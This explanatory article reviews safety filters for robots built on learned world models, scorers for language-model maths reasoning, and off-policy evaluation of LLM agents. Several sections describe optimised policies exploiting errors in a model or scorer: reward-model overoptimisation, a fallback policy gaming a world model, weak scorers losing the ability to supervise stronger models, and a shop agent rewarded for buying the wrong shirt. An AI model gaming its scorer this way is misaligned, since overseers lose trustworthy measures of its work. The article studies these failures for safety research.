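$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

In the road example from the earlier sections, suppose the margin is 1 on the road and −1 in the ditch, and the discount is 0.9. The safety value is then 0.92 at the centre and 0.07 at the edge. From the centre, a careful step leads to an average safety value of 0.91 and a fast step to 0.67, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the fast step. In the faulty model, cars nearly always recover from the edge, so the edge has a safety value of 0.90. The average for the fast step rises to 0.97, and the filter allows it.

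### A value for the right policy, but with the wrong data

The safety value avoids the earlier problem with the careful driver's value function, which couldn't score the fast driver because it assumed careful driving after a single fast step. A safety filter needs that kind of assumption, because it is used to check what would happen if the task policy made one more movement and the fallback policy then took over. The assumption is reasonable here because the fallback policy can actually take over.

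The same filter can therefore guard different task policies. Nakamura and colleagues used one filter for a person steering the arm and for two policies that imitated people. One of these policies had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations in which the opening was secretly sealed. The filter reduced that policy's spills by 63.6 percent over 15 attempts, which corresponds to 11 spills without the filter and 4 with it.

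But the value is only as good as the model's predictions for the fallback policy, which nobody had run when the data were collected. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly solved value function would provide assurance only with respect to the training data. In their test with a simulated car, they started each imagined rollout from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far.

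Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When a model was trained on drives without any right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could have prevented it.

### The car that jumped out of danger

The opposite error, rating an unsafe state as safe, is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a toy car that must stay out of a rectangular region. The training data contain no drives into that region, and when the world model simulates one, it predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A safety value trained on such rollouts would rate the region as safe.

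Their main simulation shows how a filter can have this problem even when the task policy is familiar. A robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. The world model was trained on 3,000 runs of the same task policy that the filter would later guard, so the data covered that policy well.

The mismatch arises because the fallback policy is trained to raise its safety value inside the model, which can lead it to exploit the model's errors (model exploitation). Suppose the task policy has always pulled the block gently, and the fallback policy tries a sharp sideways jerk. Because the training data contains no such jerk, the model may predict that the stack stays up. Training then favours the jerk, and the next prediction starts from a standing stack when the real one would have fallen. As a result, the filter overestimates the fallback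 policy's chance of keeping the stack up and intervenes too late, and the fallback policy may itself knock the stack over. Seo and colleagues saw both problems when they tested a plain latent safety filter on a harder version of the task.

Their remedy, UNISafe, trains five small networks to predict the next latent state. Each predicts a probability distribution $\hat f_k$, and the uncertainty is

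$$u = H\Big(\tfrac15\sum_k \hat f_k\Big) - \tfrac15\sum_k H(\hat f_k),$$

where $H$ (a Rényi entropy) measures how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms cancel and $u$ is 0. If they make confident but different predictions, $u$ is large. The aim is to separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness. UNISafe then replaces the margin with

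$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell,\; \kappa\,(\varepsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative whenever $u$ exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, so the filter counts a very uncertain prediction as a failure, much as MOReL stops a rollout at an unknown state and action.

### Fewer failures and more unfinished tasks

Seo and colleagues tested the filters from 1,000 random starting positions. They included CQL and COMBO, two methods that lower the values of unusual actions without measuring uncertainty. COMBO extends CQL's approach to rollouts in a world model.

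| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, measuring uncertainty by variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy. Its failure rate was 10 percentage points lower than the plain filter's, but its rate of unfinished runs was 7 points higher and its success rate only 4 points higher. The version in the last row, which doesn't separate missing data from randomness, had about the same failure rate as UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

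COMBO replaced more than half of the task policy's actions without reducing failures. Seo and colleagues explain that directly lowering values shifts where they turn negative, so zero no longer separates safe states from states where failure is unavoidable. They used held-out data to choose a new threshold for these methods, but this wasn't enough. Pessimistic scores can still be good for choosing between policies, as in the earlier examples, because those scores are compared with each other, whereas a filter compares each score with a fixed number.

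A task policy trained with a penalty on uncertain predictions, similar to MOPO's, failed in 63 percent of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26 percent, but a third of the runs were unfinished.

In the most relevant test, a policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations replaced the original task policy. The new policy failed in 44 percent of runs without a filter and in 51 percent with the plain filter, which had been trained on the old policy's data. The world model's average error on unfiltered runs was 89.8 for the new policy and 59.3 for the old one, which suggests that the new policy reached less familiar states. UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 15 percent but left 28 percent of runs unfinished.

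In a hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga, taking a block from a tower and placing it on top. Seo and colleagues replayed the movements from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82 percent of the replays with the plain filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe, even though they had given the plain filter a stricter threshold. The replays included only failed attempts, so they don't show how often UNISafe would interrupt good play. The blocks also kept roughly the same arrangement throughout. Seo and colleagues say the model can't reliably protect a tower with an entirely different arrangement, although it can recognise such a tower as unfamiliar and stop.

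### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold $\varepsilon$ determines how much disagreement counts as a failure. Seo and colleagues set it using *conformal prediction*, which turns a sample of past scores into a cutoff with a known error rate.

For the block task, they kept 100 recorded runs out of training. For each run, they found the level of uncertainty that 95 percent of its steps stayed below. They then took the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold. If a new run is of the same kind as these, its level is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 possible positions relative to the other 100. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 96/101, or just over 95 percent.

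This limits false alarms, so that at most about one familiar run in twenty will have more than 5 percent of its steps flagged as unfamiliar. Missed dangers have no matching limit, because nobody has a representative sample of situations absent from the data. If the five networks happened to agree on half of all unfamiliar movements, the filter would miss that half, and the limit on false alarms would still hold.

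A prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar. Seo and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that suddenly goes 1.5 times as fast when it enters a slippery zone. They had trained the world model on 1,500 drives without such a zone. UNISafe's networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

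This test changed the world but kept the same policy, as with the worn tyres earlier, so it isn't a case of covariate shift. More drives under the old conditions wouldn't have helped. The crash shows that networks can agree and still be wrong when conditions change, but it doesn't show how often they would fail to flag the unfamiliar states that a new policy reaches.

After each step, Cao and Bansal's method measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one inferred from the new camera image. It then uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within a certain radius of the next prediction. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, so the radius grew and the fallback policy steered away in time.

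The radius comes from recent errors, with a setting $\alpha_t$ for the share of errors that may exceed it. After each step,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the values they used for the robot arms, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error outside the radius lowers the setting by 0.04, which widens the radius. An error inside it raises the setting by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside, and in the long run this holds however the conditions change.

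But a very large radius would include latent states that make no physical sense, so Cao and Bansal cap it using recorded runs. Their guarantee for the capped radius again assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the fallback policy takes over, because the recorded runs may contain no recovery movements. UNISafe's threshold has the same weakness.

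Cao and Bansal also made 480 runs with a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In some runs, the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, and UNISafe prevented many of these failures because its networks disagreed about the unusual action. In others, the model received camera images that were ten steps old, and the best competing method rescued half as many runs as Cao and Bansal's. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of change, since disagreement rose with the unfamiliar action but not reliably with the outdated images.

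Observed error is also limited because it becomes available only after the robot has acted. In the driving example, a driver who closely tracks the faulty model's errors at the centre gets no warning about the edge, and discovers the problem only by driving into the ditch. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say that it doesn't formally guarantee safety.

Some conditions, such as how much oil is on a spatula, stay hidden even when their effects appear in the world model's training data. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train the fallback policy against an opponent that picks the worst next state that is plausible under the model. In tests with a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. They exclude latent states unlike the training data because including them would make the safety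 filter too cautious, so the method isn't designed for dangers absent from that data.

### How many safe actions does a filter refuse?

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured how much a safety filter's caution hinders a planner in a simulated maze. The planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and the filter brakes the ball if a push seems likely to send it into a wall or a movable block.

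The filters were calibrated on hazardous actions instead of familiar ones, which does limit missed dangers. A classifier rated the danger of 598 actions that a simulator had labeled hazardous, and the threshold was set at the 11th lowest rating. A new hazard of the same kind then gets past the filter with a probability of at most 2 percent.

The three filters they compared differ only in the latent state that the classifier reads:

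| Latent state | Safe actions refused | Block hazards allowed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| From a separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of reachable goals, but 48 percent of all its runs ended in a collision, compared with 7 percent when the separate network was the filter. Stricter settings make the filters refuse more safe actions. If only 0.2 percent of hazards may get through, the three filters refuse 67, 64 and 28 percent of them.

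The first two filters do badly because their latent states retain little information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, which makes the same push safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's own latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, so it could avoid the hazard only by refusing the safe push too. The separate network's filter got both decisions right in 86 percent of the pairs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Towards Safe World Models* that a latent state can contain everything a robot needs for its task but leave out something that matters for safety.

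To measure this directly, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and calculated the *overlap*, the percentage of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard. The overlap was 96 to 97 percent for the world model's own latent state, 94 to 96 percent for the second, and 44 to 46 percent for the separate network. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that percentage of safe actions to stop every recorded hazard. The trained filters refuse fewer because they can distinguish cases within a cell and may let 2 percent of hazards through.

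That 2 percent applies to hazards from random pushes, because those pushes produced the calibration data. The filter on the world model's own latent state let through 1.8 percent of all such hazards, but 15.3 percent of those caused by the block. If a planner seldom steered towards walls but often towards the block, far more than 2 percent of its hazardous pushes could get through. Mootz and colleagues leave a guarantee for the planner's own actions to future work.

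## Does the same mismatch affect models that score language-model outputs?

A model trained to score one language model's outputs can go wrong in the same way when it scores outputs from a different language model or a later version of the same one. The policy is the language model, and the state is the question plus the reply so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, in a maths solution, the next step of reasoning.

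Generating plain text doesn't require a learned world model, because adding a word always produces the old text plus that word. A scoring model still has to learn how good a text is.

### Finished and unfinished answers

A *reward model* scores a finished answer. Developers often train it on pairs of answers in which people have picked the better one. A *value model* scores an unfinished answer by its chance of ending well. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a process reward model should judge whether the step is correct, not what it may lead to. But many process reward models are really value models because of how developers label the training data.

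A reward model that scores finished answers can have one correct target for all language models, because whether 56 is the right answer to 7 × 8 doesn't depend on which model wrote it. A new model's answers may be unlike the training data, but that is ordinary covariate shift. The chance that an unfinished answer ends well does depend on which model finishes it, just as the value of a fast step at the centre of the road depended on which policy drove afterwards.

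### Whose continuations supply the label?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, wanted scores for single steps without paying people to check them. They took a partial solution $s$ and had a language model, the *completer*, finish it $N$ times. They then compared the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known right answer $a^*$. One version of their label is the share that match:

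$$\hat y(s) = \frac{\text{number of continuations with } a_j = a^*}{N}.$$

Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, with no discount. Then $V^{\text{completer}}(s)$, the completer's average return from $s$, is the probability that it gets the answer right. The label $\hat y(s)$ estimates this probability.

Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic slip that a strong model notices and repairs in 8 of 10 continuations, and a weak model in 2 of 10. Suppose also that if the same step is written correctly but awkwardly, either model finishes the solution successfully in 5 of 10.

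| | Step with the slip | Awkward step |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the strong model continues | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value if the weak model continues | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Is the step correct? | No | Yes |

Both labels for the slip are correct, 0.8 for the strong model and 0.2 for the weak one. But if the weak model chose its steps using the strong model's values, it would keep the slip and succeed 20 percent of the time instead of 50.

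For training, Wang, Li and colleagues used a cruder label, which is 1 if any of eight continuations is right and 0 otherwise. Its average is $1-(1-V)^8$, so it also depends on the completer. The slip would get a 1 nearly always from the strong model and 83 percent of the time from the weak model. A scorer trained on such labels learns to accept errors that the completer can repair.

This shows up in a test by Zhang and colleagues, who collected 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the wrong step in an average of 3.8 percent of cases across four sets of problems. When the same base model was trained on fewer solutions, in which people had marked whether each step was correct, it found the wrong step in 38.2 percent.

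The two kinds of score also need to be combined differently. If the value is 0.8 after each of three steps, the chance of success is 0.8, but multiplying the three scores, as many researchers do, gives 0.51 and penalises long solutions. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last step's score when the labels come from continuations.

### Scoring another model's text

Wang, Li and colleagues took their training solutions from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the continuations from another 7-billion-parameter model. They then used the resulting scorers to pick the best of 256 solutions by much larger models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved this way and by majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, on school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH500).

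| Model that wrote the solutions | School: vote | School: scorer | Harder: vote | Harder: scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 | 93.2 | 39.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6 | 90.9 | 44.2 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 | 93.3 | 45.4 | 47.0 |

So values learned from small models can help choose among a larger model's solutions. But the models had trained on closely related maths exercises, so their solutions were probably quite similar.

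The results were worse on text from newer models. Zhang and colleagues had scorers pick the best of eight solutions by two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, and averaged the results over seven sets of problems:

| How the answer was chosen | 7B model's solutions | 72B model's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Original 7B *Math-Shepherd* scorer | 64.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 7B scorer, *Math-Shepherd* data | 64.3 | 69.5 |
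| Qwen 7B scorer, human labels | 64.9 | 69.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 7B scorer | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 72B scorer | 69.3 | 70.7 |

The three scorers trained on other models' text all did worse than a simple vote. A mismatch may contribute to this but can't fully explain it, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a scorer on solutions that included the Qwen2.5-Math models' own, with the any-of-eight label, and it reached only 65.5 on the 7B model's solutions.

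Their final 7B scorer beat the vote on the 7B model's solutions but not on the 72B model's. Models of both sizes had supplied training solutions, so this isn't a clean test of unfamiliar text either. Zhang and colleagues think a 7B scorer may struggle to supervise a 72B model. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that a small scorer did worse than a vote on a large model's solutions. In these comparisons, a scorer's size may matter as much as where its training text came from.

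All of these figures measure accuracy in maths. None of the tests included harmful answers, and a scorer that is good at picking the right answer may still be poor at detecting a harmful one.

### A scorer that falls behind its model

Training a language model to earn higher scores changes the text it writes. Wang, Li and colleagues used step scores to train a model called Mistral-7B, and compared their scorer with a vote before and after:

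| | School: vote | School: scorer | Harder: vote | Harder: scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.9 | 87.1 | 35.1 | 37.3 |
| After training | 87.4 | 88.4 | 42.3 | 41.1 |

Training improved the model, but the scorer became less useful for choosing among the new model's solutions. On the harder problems, it fell 1.2 points behind the vote. That is only six problems out of 500, so there is stronger evidence that the scorer lost its lead than that it fell behind. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the old scorer wasn't good enough to supervise the improved model. Training may also have removed the errors the scorer could detect and left the ones it missed.

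Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured how reward models for finished answers fail under this kind of optimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The large model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. They called this *overoptimisation*. This is model exploitation with a reward model in place of a world model.

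The simplest way to optimise is to sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the true score then follows

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, choosing from 8 answers gives a true score of 0.80, and choosing from about 150 gives the maximum of 1.00. Choosing from 60,000, the largest number they tried, gives only 0.66.

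Random errors alone would not cause this fall. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so average quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other structure. For example, they may be larger for answers unlike those in the training pairs.

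Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the constraint used in offline reinforcement learning, didn't raise the true score at a given distance from that model. It had an effect like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their "true" score also came from another model, so the experiment didn't measure what people would have preferred or whether the answers were safe.

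*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for people's, the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, $R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, fitted well. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

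*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines the extent to which overoptimisation limits the performance training can achieve. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. Such a law would help developers decide how many new labels to buy.

### What it costs to refresh the scorer

The obvious remedy is to collect outputs from the current language model, label them and retrain the scorer. For a reward model, the old labels are still correct, so developers can keep them and add the new ones, much as DAgger adds an expert's new labels to its earlier data.

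A value model needs more work because its old labels are the values of an earlier model. If developers only added new labels, the value model would learn a mixture of the old and new values. Developers therefore have to relabel the old partial solutions by having the current model finish them again, or discard them.

The *Math-Shepherd* data contain about 440,000 solutions. If each had six steps, a refresh with eight continuations per step would require about 21 million continuations. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computing but say it is still much cheaper than human labelling. A refresh also requires problems with a known answer, which rules out most essays and advice. They left repeated rounds of training for future work, so their results don't show how much of the lost lead a refresh would recover.

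Labels for whether each step is correct avoid part of this problem because they stay valid when the language model changes. They also worked better for locating errors. On an error-location benchmark scored from 0 to 100, Zhang and colleagues' scorer trained on human labels got 56.5. Scorers trained on continuations got 28.9 with the *Math-Shepherd* data and 40.1 with a larger dataset of their own.

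But a correct step may still leave the model with a problem it can't finish. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that values are better suited to step-by-step search. Using values this way requires generating new continuations when the model changes.

### Judging an agent from other agents' logs

Language models also work as *agents*, which take actions such as searching a website and then read the result. The next state depends on the website as well as on what the model writes, so predicting it requires a world model.

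In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested off-policy evaluation of language-model agents on question answering, science tasks, household tasks described in text, and a simulated online shop. Each test used 256 to 744 recorded trajectories from agents other than those being evaluated. Importance sampling was unusable because the trajectories' weights varied by 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

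Even the recorded action can be hard to attribute to the language model. In one household task, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when the agent was already there. The surrounding software replaced this with an allowed command, "go to cabinet 1", and the agent walked away from the garbage can. The policy is therefore the language model and the software together. The exact probability of a command is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that the software would turn into it, which is impractical to calculate.

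The ADWM method compresses each observation into 64 numbers. The agent reads a translation of these numbers and chooses an action, and a diffusion model generates the next 64. Other networks predict the reward and whether the task has ended. ADWM also steers the simulation towards observations that make the agent's later actions more probable.

Liu and colleagues claim that with a perfect model of the recorded trajectories, this steering can reproduce the new agent's trajectories exactly. But their proof multiplies the old agent's probabilities by the new agent's without dividing by the old ones. If the old agent chose an action 90 percent of the time and the new one chooses it 50 percent of the time, the result after rescaling is still 90 percent instead of 50. In the simulation, the new agent chooses its own actions, but the steering still changes how the environment responds, whereas a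 real website doesn't adapt its pages to suit the agent.

The steering improved the rankings, and ADWM's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the real results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the six tests ranked only five versions of a single agent, made by replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. A method could do well by giving lower estimates to versions with more random actions. The standard version of fitted Q evaluation scored about 0.9 on every test because its formula always lowers the estimate as randomness increases. When Liu and colleagues corrected for this, its average fell to 0.10.

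The predicted values were far too high:

| Agent | Real result | Predicted | Real result, all actions random | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science tasks | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Household tasks, first agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| Household tasks, second agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Online shop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

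In the fourth row, a version that never succeeded in 72 real attempts got a predicted value of 0.778, almost the same as the version that succeeded a quarter of the time. One likely reason for the high values is that training repeated each successful trajectory five times because successes were rare. Liu and colleagues also found that lower prediction error on held-out data didn't reliably accompany better estimates of an agent's value.

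They suggest using ADWM to rank agents and then running only the best agents or those hardest to distinguish. That seems reasonable if the ranking is stable, but it wasn't for the second household agent. Its rank correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across random seeds, and reached 0.80 only when the estimates were averaged over five seeds.

The rewards in these tests measure success at the task, not safety. In the shop, one recorded agent was told to buy a purple shirt in extra small. It bought from a listing that offered neither the colour nor the size, and received a reward of 0.73 out of 1. An evaluator that predicted this reward perfectly would rate buying the wrong shirt as mostly successful.
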